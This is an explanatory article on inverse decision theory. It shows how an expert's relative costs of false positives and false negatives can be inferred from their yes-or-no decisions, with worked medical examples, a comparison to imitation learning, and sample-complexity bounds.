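# Inverse decision theory: inferring an expert's loss function from the expert's classifications

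## What do an expert's classifications reveal about the expert's priorities?

Inverse decision theory (IDT) is a method for inferring, from a person's yes-or-no decisions, how that person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Ordinary decision theory derives the best decision from probabilities, such as how likely a patient is to be ill, and losses, such as how bad it is to miss an illness or to treat someone who is well. IDT instead starts from the probabilities and the decisions, and solves for the losses that would make those decisions the best available.

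Inverse decision theory infers losses from decisions because people find losses hard to state. A hospital can estimate from its records how often a given pattern of symptoms turns out to be a heart attack, but its doctors would find it harder to say how many unnecessary treatments are as bad as one missed heart attack. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) cites evidence that people have more trouble reasoning about such preferences in the abstract than deciding concrete cases. The problem also arises outside medicine. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) mentions a government that must decide which travellers to quarantine during an outbreak, and a court that must decide whether to convict on circumstantial evidence. Which travellers the government quarantines depends on how it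 weighs public health against freedom of movement, even if no one has written that weighting down.

The curriculum vitae of the statistician Swartz (2024) lists a talk called "Inverse Decision Theory" in July 2003. He had completed his doctorate two months earlier, and he describes it as foundational work for inverse decision theory. *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) later presented the approach in a statistics journal and applied it to cervical cancer screening.

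### A doctor, a patient and two ways to be wrong

In Laidlaw and Russell's running example, an emergency room doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. This example is enough to introduce all the notation.

X stands for everything the doctor observes about a patient, such as medical records and test results, and x for the observations in one particular case. Y is the correct decision, which is 1 if the patient is having a heart attack and 0 if not. Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the doctor's decision, which is 1 to treat the patient and 0 not to. The doctor follows a decision rule h that turns each set of observations into a decision, so Ŷ = h(X). D is the joint distribution of X and Y, which gives how often each set of observations occurs and how often patients with those observations are having a heart attack.

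The doctor must decide without knowing Y, but can use q(x), the posterior probability that Y = 1 given everything observed about case x. A young man with chest pain after a fall might have q(x) = 0.02, and an older man with a badly abnormal heart trace might have q(x) = 0.90.

Two decisions and two states of the patient make four possible outcomes, and a loss function assigns a cost to each of them:

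| | Y = 0 (no heart attack) | Y = 1 (heart attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = 0 (not treated) | C00 | C01 (false negative) |
| Ŷ = 1 (treated) | C10 (false positive) | C11 |

The first index is the decision made and the second is the correct decision. So C10 is the cost of treating someone who did not need treatment, and C01 is the cost of sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Costs can be something other than money; Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. Correct decisions can also have a cost. A patient who needs the treatment may still suffer side effects, which C11 includes.

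For either kind of patient, the wrong decision must incur a greater loss than the right one: C10 > C00 and C01 > C11. Elkan calls these the "reasonableness" conditions and shows what happens if one fails. A doctor who thought treating healthy people was no worse than leaving them alone, but who still minded missing heart attacks, could do no better than to treat everybody, so there would be no trade-off to infer from that doctor's decisions.

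### Why four costs come down to one number

The doctor's decisions depend on only one unknown, although the learner observing the doctor seems to have four to find. This follows from a few lines of algebra.

The doctor's expected cost per patient is the sum of the four costs, each multiplied by how often its outcome occurs:

P(Ŷ=0, Y=0)·C00 + P(Ŷ=1, Y=0)·C10 + P(Ŷ=0, Y=1)·C01 + P(Ŷ=1, Y=1)·C11

Now, the doctor controls who gets treatment but has no control over who is having a heart attack. Every patient without one ends up either correctly left alone or wrongly treated, so P(Ŷ=0, Y=0) equals P(Y=0) − P(Ŷ=1, Y=0). In the same way P(Ŷ=1, Y=1) equals P(Y=1) − P(Ŷ=0, Y=1). Put both into the sum, collect terms, and only the two error rates remain, along with a constant:

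expected cost = (C10 − C00)·P(false positive) + (C01 − C11)·P(false negative) + b

Here P(false positive) is short for P(Ŷ=1, Y=0), P(false negative) for P(Ŷ=0, Y=1), and b = P(Y=0)·C00 + P(Y=1)·C11. The term b is the expected loss of a doctor who never errs. It is the same for every decision rule, so it doesn't affect which rule is best.

Two weights are left, the extra cost of a false positive and the extra cost of a false negative. Call their sum a, so that a = C10 + C01 − C00 − C11, and take it outside:

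expected cost = a·[c·P(false positive) + (1 − c)·P(false negative)] + b

where

c = (C10 − C00) / (C10 + C01 − C00 − C11)

Since a is positive, the rule that minimizes the bracket also minimizes the whole expression. Besides the error rates, the bracket contains only the loss parameter c, which is the cost of a false positive when the costs of the two errors are scaled to sum to 1. The reasonableness conditions guarantee that c lies strictly between 0 and 1. The higher a doctor's c, the more the doctor leans towards leaving doubtful patients untreated. The cost ratio, (1 − c)/c, is often easier to think about, because it is the number of false positives the doctor would accept to avoid one false negative.

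Adding a constant to both entries in one column of the table raises the loss for every patient of that kind by the same amount, whatever the doctor does, so the column's baseline doesn't affect which choice is best. The unit of measurement doesn't either. A quicker way to get the count is therefore to subtract the two baselines and the unit from the table's four numbers, which leaves one.

Two doctors can have different loss functions but the same value of c. Suppose the first assigns no loss to correct decisions and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so C00 = 0, C10 = 1, C01 = 9 and C11 = 0. Then c = 1/10 = 0.1. The second assigns a loss of 2 to every treatment, whether or not the patient needed it, and a loss of 20 to every missed heart attack, so C00 = 0, C10 = 2, C01 = 20 and C11 = 2. Then c = 2/(2 + 20 − 0 − 2) = 2/20 = 0.1.

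The second table looks less tidy but is probably closer to how people think about costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces its pattern, a fixed cost for acting and a larger loss for failing to act, back to work by Angstrom in 1922. The cost ratio in this table is 9, not 10 (20 divided by 2), because a patient who has a heart attack and gets treatment still incurs the cost of 2. Treating that patient therefore saves 18, which is 9 times the cost of treatment.

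Suppose that 1,000 patients come in and 100 of them are having heart attacks. One rule leads to 200 needless treatments and 5 missed heart attacks, while a stricter rule leads to 60 needless treatments and 25 missed heart attacks. The total loss under the two rules is 245 and 285 for the first doctor, and 690 and 770 for the second. Both doctors prefer the less strict rule, and they would also agree about any other pair of rules. But the difference between the two rules is 40 for the first doctor and 80 for the second, and the second doctor's totals also include 200 units that no change of rule could remove.

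Reducing the losses to c therefore discards their scale and baseline. A learner who sees only decisions cannot distinguish a doctor who considers both errors disastrous from one who considers both slightly bad, if the two doctors weigh the errors in the same proportion. The learner also cannot tell how burdensome the doctor thinks treatment is for patients who need it, because c depends on C01 and C11 only through their difference, C01 − C11.

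An example from Elkan shows that the loss function matters for some purposes. A well-known set of German credit data came with a cost table for a bank: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for each correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whatever the applicant would have done, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost, and the forgone profit should be recorded as a gain of 1 on each loan that is repaid. He compares a bank that has one customer for each combination of decision and outcome with a bank that has four customers who borrow and repay. The difference in total cost between the banks is 8 under his corrected table but 6 under the published one. Yet if refusing counts as decision 1 and defaulting as Y = 1, both tables give c = 1/6, so a bank would make the same loans with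 either. Either table is therefore enough to predict or judge the bank's decisions, but calculating what those decisions cost requires the correct one.

### The threshold

With the costs reduced to c, the best decision for a single patient is easy to find. Suppose the probability of a heart attack is q. If the doctor treats, the only possible error is a false positive, which costs c and happens with probability 1 − q. If the doctor does not treat, the only possible error is a false negative, which costs 1 − c and happens with probability q. The two expected costs are

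- treat: c(1 − q)
- do not treat: (1 − c)q

Treating is at least as good as not treating when c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q. This expands to c − cq ≤ q − cq, which simplifies to c ≤ q. So the rule is to choose 1 when q(x) is at least c, and 0 otherwise.

A doctor with c = 0.1 treats a patient with q = 0.30, because the expected loss is 0.07 with treatment and 0.27 without it. The same doctor does not treat a patient with q = 0.06, because the expected loss is 0.094 with treatment and 0.054 without it. The unscaled losses of the second doctor above give the same decisions. Treatment always has a loss of 2, while not treating has an expected loss of 20 × 0.30 = 6 when q = 0.30 and 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 when q = 0.06.

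The expected cost over all patients is the average of these individual costs, so a doctor who is free to decide each case separately minimises it by minimising the cost for each patient. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any optimal rule agrees with this threshold rule, with probability 1, except on patients for whom q(x) is exactly c. For those patients, both choices cost c(1 − c), so the doctor may do either. The convention here is that the doctor treats them.

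So a decision to treat doesn't show that the doctor believes the patient is having a heart attack. With c = 0.1, the doctor treats some patients who are probably fine. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can rationally block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical version of the rule, Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. In this model, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. In the notation above, B is C01 − C11 and H is C10 − C00, so the threshold equals c and B/H is the cost ratio. For the second doctor, B = 18 and H = 2, so the threshold is again 0.1.

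### Five patients, read backwards

The threshold rule makes it simple for the learner to work backwards from decisions to costs. If the doctor treats a patient, c is at most that patient's q; otherwise, c is higher than q. Robertson and colleagues describe this as directional information. Each classification shows which side of the patient's q the threshold is on, but not how far away it is.

Suppose the learner watches a doctor decide five cases.

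| q(x) | Doctor's decision | What follows for c | What follows for the cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | not treated | above 0.02 | below 49 |
| 0.06 | not treated | above 0.06 | below 15.7 |
| 0.12 | treated | at most 0.12 | at least 7.3 |
| 0.30 | treated | at most 0.30 | at least 2.3 |
| 0.90 | treated | at most 0.90 | at least 0.1 |

The value of c is therefore above 0.06 and at most 0.12, so this doctor would accept between about 7 and 16 unnecessary treatments to avoid one missed heart attack.

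Only two of the five patients set the bounds on the ratio, the ones on either side of the point where the doctor switches from not treating to treating. The decision to treat someone with a 90 percent chance of a heart attack rules out only the view that an unnecessary treatment is more than nine times as bad as a missed heart attack, which hardly anybody holds. A sixth patient with q = 0.09 would narrow the range further, because the doctor's decision would show whether the ratio is above about 10. The number of cases needed to reach a given precision depends on how often patients near the switch turn up.

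The ratio of the doctor's loss from a missed heart attack to the loss from an unnecessary treatment describes the doctor's choice at the margin, where a slightly lower threshold would lead to a few more unnecessary treatments and a few fewer missed heart attacks. It can't be inferred from the total errors, because those depend on which patients happened to come in. Among the three treated patients, the expected number of unnecessary treatments is 0.88 + 0.70 + 0.10 = 1.68, and among the two untreated ones, the expected number of missed heart attacks is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. That is 21 false positives for each false negative, which falls outside the range just inferred for the ratio of losses.

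Researchers who evaluate medical tests routinely interpret a threshold as a ratio of harms. *Decision curve analysis*, a method for comparing diagnostic tests and risk models, relies on this interpretation. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more, but not if it were lower. For him, a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The same conversion appears in *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a cardiology paper from October 2026, which reports results at thresholds from 5 to 30 percent, or harm ratios from 19 down to a little over 2. In these cases, the analysts choose a threshold or try a range of them. IDT is for cases where nobody has stated a threshold and the learner has only the expert's decisions.

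Low thresholds like the doctor's in the example do occur in emergency medicine. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* uses Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a threshold of 2.0 percent for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. But this is a threshold for testing, below which doctors might skip a formal work-up, so it does not translate directly into a cost ratio for treatment.

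### What the learner has, and what the learner takes on trust

In the basic problem, the learner has the distribution D and a sample of cases with the expert's decisions, (x₁, ŷ₁) to (xₘ, ŷₘ), where the cases are drawn independently from D. The learner uses D to compute q for each case, then picks any c for which q is at or above c in every treated case and below c in every untreated case. The sample doesn't need to include the patients' true conditions, because D already specifies how observations relate to heart attacks, and the doctor didn't know the true conditions either.

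The restriction to two options is less severe than it looks. Laidlaw and Russell note that a choice among many options can be broken down into choices between pairs, as long as the expert's preference between any two options does not depend on which others are available.

The step from decisions to priorities needs three assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The inference assumes that the expert's beliefs match D. If the learner computes q = 0.06 for a patient, the doctor must also have put the risk at 0.06, or at least acted as if it were 0.06. A doctor with c = 0.12 who overestimated every risk by a factor of two would start treating at a true risk of 0.06, and the learner would report a cost ratio of nearly 16 instead of about 7. Laidlaw and Russell concede that even the learner rarely knows D in practice, and they leave estimating it to standard statistical methods.

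IDT assumes that the expert minimises expected loss and can use any decision rule to do so. This is a strong assumption about a tired person in a busy emergency room, and there is some evidence against it. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds have typically seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. The explanations they consider include that people often violate expected utility theory, on which the model rests, that analysts have applied the model to the wrong clinical problems, and that analysts have left out the decision-maker's own values. Basic IDT allows only the last of these, because it attributes any gap between the textbook threshold and the doctor's to a difference in costs. If a doctor treated the patient at 0.06 and sent home the one at 0.12, no value of c would fit, which would reveal a problem.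 But if a doctor errs consistently, some value of c still fits, so the learner can't detect the error.

The result can also be used more cautiously. Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007) point out in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* that one can find the losses under which a rule *would* be optimal without believing that it is, and then ask whether any reasonable person could hold them. On that reading, the five decisions make sense for someone with a cost ratio between about 7 and 16, but they don't establish whether this doctor is such a person.

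The method assumes that the expert cares about a weighted sum of the two errors, not some more complicated score. It also assumes that the costs depend only on Y and Ŷ. A missed heart attack must therefore count the same in every patient, and so must an unnecessary treatment, although a drug that causes bleeding is more dangerous for some people than for others. This assumption also fails in Elkan's example of card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a payment of x dollars earns the bank 2 percent of x if the payment is legitimate and loses it all of x if not. The bank should then refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.40, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 0.04. A bank that refused the $1,000 payment at a 5 percent risk of fraud and approved the $10 one at 30 percent would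 be acting consistently, but no single c would fit its decisions.

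## How does this differ from learning a classifier from the same labels?

A hospital with a file of the doctor's past decisions has two simpler options than inferring c. It could train a classifier, a program that assigns each case to 0 or 1, to decide as the doctor did. Or it could ignore the doctor's decisions and train the classifier on which patients turned out to be having heart attacks. These approaches can use the same patients, but they need different information and produce different results.

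| Task | What the learner starts with | What comes out | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Cases with the correct decisions Y, and a loss fixed in advance | A decision rule | Low loss on new cases |
| Imitation | Cases with the expert's decisions Ŷ | A decision rule | Agreement with the expert on new cases |
| IDT | The distribution D, and cases with the expert's decisions Ŷ | The loss parameter c | An estimate close to the expert's c |

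Cost-sensitive learning is supervised learning in which different errors have different known costs, and the task is to find a classifier with a low expected cost. IDT does the reverse, inferring the costs from the classifications. Elkan notes that standard algorithms aim for accuracy, so in effect they use a threshold of 0.5, which suits only someone with c = 0.5. One remedy is to change the mix of training examples. By Elkan's theorem, multiplying the number of negative examples by c/(1 − c) makes such an algorithm behave as if its threshold were c. For the doctor with c = 0.1, the factor is 1/9, so the hospital would keep one in nine of the patients without heart attacks. But Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends estimating q(x) from the original data and then applying the threshold.

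In the forward problem, the costs must come from outside the data. For bankruptcy prediction, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites one estimate that passing an insolvent company as solvent is as bad as about 35 false alarms, and another of 10 to 50. The first corresponds to a c of about 0.03, and the second to a c between 0.02 and 0.09. IDT would infer the ratio that auditors themselves act on from their verdicts and the companies' chances of failing.

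### Why the expert's labels can't double as the truth

IDT compares the doctor's decisions with how likely each patient was to be ill, which the decisions alone don't show. Suppose the learner has only the decisions and assumes they were all correct. Of the five patients in the earlier example, it records the three the doctor treated as heart attacks and the other two as healthy. The risk is then 1 for everyone treated and 0 for everyone else. With no doubtful cases, every c between 0 and 1 fits the decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably recover c when the right answer is always certain, and treating the expert's labels as the truth makes every problem one of that kind.

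Even if doctors sometimes decide similar cases differently, a model trained on their decisions estimates the chance that a doctor treats the patient, whereas inverse decision theory (IDT) needs the chance that the patient is ill. If the learner uses the first probability in place of the second, a threshold of 0.5 reproduces at least as many decisions as any other, because above it the doctors treat more often than not. The learner would then infer that the doctors consider treating a healthy patient and failing to treat an ill one equally bad, whatever they really think.

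So the information about Y has to come from another source, such as follow-up records. These can cover different patients, as long as the same observations imply the same risk in both groups. But sometimes the decision itself prevents the follow-up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) is about predicting neurological recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. One way to supply the missing labels is to use the label a panel of experts agrees on. As the paper points out, this assumes that experts are correct whenever they are consistent, which nobody can verify.

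Many datasets contain labels like these. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) describes a mushroom dataset, drawn from a field guide, that has only the labels "edible" and "poisonous" and no record of which species were of unknown edibility. Labeling a doubtful mushroom "poisonous" is a decision much like the doctor's, because eating a poisonous mushroom is worse than throwing away an edible one.

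### Measurements or decisions?

A common alternative is to treat a label as a measurement with some error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides that error into the difficulty of the case, the stable tendencies of the annotator (the person who labels it), and passing circumstances such as fatigue. It attributes the stable tendencies to things like expertise, conscientiousness and ideological bias. For subjective tasks, such as spotting hate speech, it also offers a version of the model in which the truth differs between annotators. IDT suggests another source of stable differences. Two annotators can agree about how likely a scan is to show cancer, but the one who thinks a miss is worse will label it "cancer" more readily.

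Labels alone make it hard to tell which explanation is right. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), two radiologists independently marked which of 865 answers to clinical questions were high-risk. They agreed on about 60 percent, and the second radiologist marked more of them. The paper interprets this as a difference in threshold. That could mean the second radiologist was more concerned about missing a dangerous answer, or thought the answers were more dangerous.

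Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, get around this by collecting beliefs and decisions separately. They asked four language models, working on four kinds of diagnosis, for the probability that a patient had the condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then estimated the costs that best explained the decisions, given those probabilities. The estimated costs accounted for 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions. The costs that the models gave when asked accounted for only 24 to 60 percent, although the comparison favours the estimated costs because they were fitted to those same decisions.

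### Good predictions with a bad estimate of c

Suppose every patient has a q below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the doctor treats only the high-risk group. Any estimate of c between 0.1 and 0.9 reproduces every decision. Across that range, a missed heart attack goes from about nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment to about one-ninth as bad. The decisions are enough to imitate the doctor on similar patients, but they tell us very little about c, and more patients of the same kind won't help.

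An estimate ĉ gives the wrong prediction only for patients whose q lies between c and ĉ. The prediction error is the share of patients in that gap, and the estimation error is the width of the gap. A wide gap can contain very few patients, so predictions can be good even when ĉ is far from c. Ordinary learning theory guarantees good predictions from a threshold rule, but to guarantee a good estimate of c, Laidlaw and Russell also require enough patients near the threshold.

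A small error in estimating c can also cause many wrong decisions. If 40 percent of patients have a q between 0.10 and 0.11, a learner who estimates 0.11 for a doctor with c = 0.10 gets 40 percent of the decisions wrong. But these mistakes would matter little to the doctor. Each wrong decision increases the expected loss by the difference between c(1 − q) and (1 − c)q, which equals the distance between q and c. Here that is at most 0.01, on a scale where the losses from the two errors sum to 1.

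### Moving to a second clinic

The difference between copying a rule and knowing c shows up when the patients change. Suppose the doctor has c = 0.1 and relies on a single test. The test's likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given result is among ill patients than among healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A threshold of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor treats when

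likelihood ratio ≥ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − prevalence)/prevalence]

where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 1% |
| Odds of illness before the test | 1 to 9 | 1 to 99 |
| Likelihood ratio needed for treatment | 1 | 11 |
| q for a patient with a likelihood ratio of 5 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

In the first clinic, the doctor treats anyone whose result is at least as common among the ill as among the healthy. A program that copied this cut-off would also treat the patient with a likelihood ratio of 5 in the second clinic. That would be a mistake by the doctor's own standards, because the expected loss is 0.095 for treating the patient and 0.043 for not treating. The copied cut-off would be right in the second clinic only for someone with c = 0.01, who would accept 99 unnecessary treatments to avoid one missed illness. A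 learner that knows c is 0.1 can calculate the new cut-off of 11 without seeing any of the doctor's decisions there.

The calculation assumes that the clinics differ only in prevalence, so that ill patients have the same distribution of test results in both, and healthy patients do too. Elkan makes this assumption when he proves how probabilities change with the base rate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider it reasonable in many clinical settings, where the disease produces what the doctor observes. The assumption would fail if the second clinic saw patients at an earlier stage of the disease, when the test detects less.

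Copied cut-offs also perform poorly on real data. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on medical images and tested them on samples in which one class was up to ten times as common as the other. On 24 yes-or-no tasks, cut-offs tuned on balanced data did not work well on the unbalanced samples. Adjusting the networks' probabilities to the new prevalence and then choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost reduced that cost by 25 percent on average. Godau and colleagues treated both errors as equally costly, so the experiment tests the adjustment for prevalence and not any particular c.

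### Reasons to want c itself

Laidlaw and Russell give three reasons for estimating c even when good predictions are available. One is to predict what the expert will do in a new setting, such as the second clinic. For this prediction to work, the learner must know the new D, the expert's beliefs must adjust to it, and c must stay the same. The last condition can fail, since an expert might reasonably consider an unnecessary treatment worse at a clinic with few beds than at one with many.

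Experiments by Yamin and colleagues give some reason to doubt that c is always so stable. The researchers told language models the true probability of illness and checked whether costs estimated beforehand predicted how much the models' decisions improved. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, but it rose to 0.75 with costs estimated from the new decisions. The extra information therefore seems to have changed the models' apparent priorities as well as their beliefs. Doctors' priorities may be more stable than those of language models.

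The expert's beliefs may also fail to track D. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells and missed about half of them when only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous. Epping and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate at low prevalence to cognitive bias. But a rational person with a fixed c also demands stronger evidence when cancer is rarer, as the doctor should in the second clinic, so the higher miss rate doesn't establish bias by itself.

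In a field experiment, workers labelled images, 20 percent of which showed cancerous cells. These were mixed with other images on which the workers received feedback. The workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20 percent were. A learner that calculated q from the true 20 percent would infer that the feedback had changed the workers' priorities, when it may only have changed how common they thought cancerous cells were.

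We can also use c to check whether doctors follow guidelines on how to weigh the two errors. A copy of a doctor's rule wouldn't give us a number to compare with the guideline. The comparison works only if the guideline can be translated into a value of c and the doctor's beliefs match D.

Laidlaw and Russell also want to estimate c to improve on a flawed expert. If a doctor ignores a useful test, the learner can estimate the doctor's c and then find the best rule for that c, using the test. This works only if the learner has correctly described how the doctor goes wrong, because a consistent error can lead to the same decisions as a different c.

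The learner needs c to judge a rule that makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, but a rule that makes fewer errors of both kinds is better whatever the value of c. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) pursues a similar idea for more general problems by looking for objectives whose solutions beat the observed actions on every measure. Its method came closer to that goal than a standard one in 14 of 15 comparisons.

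### When imitation is the better choice

Imitation has the advantage when the learner knows D poorly, because it uses only the observations and the expert's decisions, not D. With IDT, any error in the learner's estimate of D carries over to the inferred c, as does any error in the expert's own beliefs.

Imitation also makes sense when the setting will stay the same and only the decisions matter. For example, a clinic may want software that sorts patients as its senior doctor would, and expect similar patients and tests next year. Agreement with the doctor on a new sample of cases then measures what the clinic wants, and estimating c would only add assumptions.

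A classifier trained on an expert's labels can imitate experts whom basic IDT can't describe. The bank in Elkan's card example has no single c, but a classifier that uses the payment size can learn the bank's decisions from enough examples.

A classifier trained on an expert's labels will copy the expert's mistakes, and a high rate of agreement with the expert won't reveal them. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compares the language model GPT-4.1 with pairs of clinicians on 5,105 yes-or-no judgements. The model and both clinicians agreed on 66.2 percent. These results are consistent with a model that was always right and clinicians who were right 78.5 percent of the time, but equally with clinicians who were right 87.6 percent of the time and a model that was right only when both of them agreed with it.

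## When can the loss be identified, and how many decisions does it take?

The five decisions in the first example put the doctor's c between 0.06 and 0.12. More decisions can narrow this range, but how fast depends on which patients come in, and for some patient populations the range never shrinks to a single value. The loss parameter c is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. The sample complexity is the number of decisions the learner needs to estimate c to a chosen precision with a chosen confidence.

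An expert's decisions may not be enough to identify the loss function. The same difficulty arises in inverse optimisation, the broader problem of inferring what someone is trying to minimise from their choices. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) points out that best responses alone can't reveal the objective, because any increasing transformation of it leads to the same choices. Similarly, if a doctor switches from not treating to treating at q = 0.1, the decisions alone reveal only that threshold. IDT also assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss, which lets us convert the threshold into a cost ratio of 9.

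Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) stress in *Recovering utility* that a utility function can be identifiable and still not be recoverable from a finite number of choices. For IDT, Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions are enough to infer the expert's loss function when the expert decides optimally and the learner knows D.

### How many decisions are enough?

The calculation uses three numbers. The first, ε, is the largest error in the estimate that the learner will accept, and the second, δ, is the largest acceptable chance of a bigger error. The third, p_c, is roughly the density of patients whose q is near c. More exactly, at least a share p_c·ε of patients must have a q within ε above c, and at least the same share must have a q within ε below c.

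Theorem 4.2 in Laidlaw and Russell concerns any estimate that agrees with all the observed decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ, such an estimate is within ε of c if the number of decisions, m, satisfies

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof needs only two patients. Suppose one patient's q is above c by at most ε. The doctor treats this patient, so an estimate that fits the decision can't be higher than that q, and therefore can't be higher than c + ε. Suppose another patient's q is below c by at most ε. The doctor doesn't treat this patient, so the estimate must be higher than that q, which is at least c − ε. The estimate is therefore within ε of c.

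The last step is to show that two such patients are likely to turn up. Each new patient falls outside the band above c with probability at most 1 − p_c·ε, so all m patients fall outside it with probability at most (1 − p_c·ε)^m ≤ e^(−m·p_c·ε). Once m reaches the number in the theorem, this is at most δ/2. The same bound holds for the band below c, so the chance that at least one band is empty is at most δ.

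Suppose the learner wants an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence (ε = δ = 0.05). If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1 and 74 decisions are enough. If patients near the threshold are twenty times rarer, then p_c = 0.05 and the number rises to 1,476. The learner can expect to see about 3.7 patients in each band in both cases, but in the second case it has to watch many more uninformative decisions.

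With p_c = 1, going from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises the number of decisions needed from 74 to 106. Greater precision requires a larger increase, because halving ε doubles the number.

The learner may well need the extra precision, because a small error in c can cause a large error in the cost ratio. If c is 0.10, the ratio is 9, but an error of 0.05 either way allows ratios from about 5.7 to 19. A doctor who would accept 6 unnecessary treatments to avoid one missed heart attack has different priorities from one who would accept 19.

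| Largest error in c | Cost ratios this allows if c = 0.10 | Decisions if p_c = 1 | Decisions if p_c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7 to 19 | 74 | 1,476 |
| 0.02 | 7.3 to 11.5 | 185 | 3,689 |
| 0.01 | 8.1 to 10.1 | 369 | 7,378 |

The problem is worst when c is small. Near c = 0.5, an error of 0.05 in c leaves the ratio between about 0.8 and 1.2. Near c = 0.02, where the ratio is 49, an error of 0.01 leaves it anywhere from about 32 to 99. So the ratio is hardest to estimate for doctors who consider a missed illness far worse than an unnecessary treatment.

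The formula is most useful for planning. It uses p_c, which depends on c, the number the learner is trying to find. But the learner knows D, so they can calculate the density of patients around each plausible threshold and plan for the lowest density. After observing the decisions, the learner no longer needs the formula, because the decisions set bounds on c, as they did with the five patients.

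*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes the same procedure for a company that has tested 1,000 policies and recorded which ones it launched. The company keeps only the loss functions that are consistent with every decision, and there may be none. If the company's past decisions were all bad, the method would carry the same bad judgement into future decisions.

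### Two experts who almost always agree

To show that no method could manage with far fewer decisions, Laidlaw and Russell construct two experts who are hard to tell apart. One has c = 1/2 − ε and the other has c = 1/2 + ε, so with ε = 0.05 their thresholds are 0.45 and 0.55. Nearly all of their patients are certain cases, with a q of exactly 0 or 1. The rest have a q spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, with density p_c.

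If p_c = 0.05, 1 percent of patients are uncertain cases, and the experts disagree about half of those. After 100 patients, there is a 61 percent chance that the learner has seen no patient whom the two experts would treat differently. In that case both experts would have made the same decisions, so the learner can only guess which one made them. An estimate of 0.5 or less is wrong by at least 0.05 if the expert's threshold is 0.55, and an estimate above 0.5 is wrong by more than 0.05 if the threshold is 0.45. Any method must therefore fail at least half the time in that case for one of the two experts.

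Theorem 4.11 gives the general version. For any method, there is a decision problem in which fewer than log(1/(2δ)) / (8·p_c·ε) decisions leave more than a δ chance that the error is at least ε. This bound and the number of decisions in Theorem 4.2 are both inversely proportional to p_c and ε and grow with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a better method could improve only the constants.

The two bounds differ in their constants. When p_c, ε and δ all equal 0.05, the lower bound is about 115 decisions and the upper bound is 1,476. Part of this gap arises because the proof of the lower bound counts only samples in which every patient is a certain case. Counting every sample in which the two experts would agree shows that even 459 decisions are too few.

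These rates apply to an expert who makes no mistakes. If the expert errs systematically and the learner doesn't know how, the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Why clear cases reveal nothing

If we remove the uncertain patients, the two experts always agree with each other and with every other expert whose c is between 0 and 1, because they all treat when q = 1 and none treats when q = 0. Corollary 4.12 in Laidlaw and Russell follows from this. It states that if every case is certain, then for any method and any ε below 1/4 there is a value of c for which the estimate is off by at least ε at least half the time, no matter how many decisions the learner sees.

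Deciding whether to treat a patient is a choice between two gambles, since either option can turn out to be a mistake. If q is 0, not treating carries no risk, so anyone who prefers right decisions to wrong ones will choose it. The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be only when both options carry some risk.

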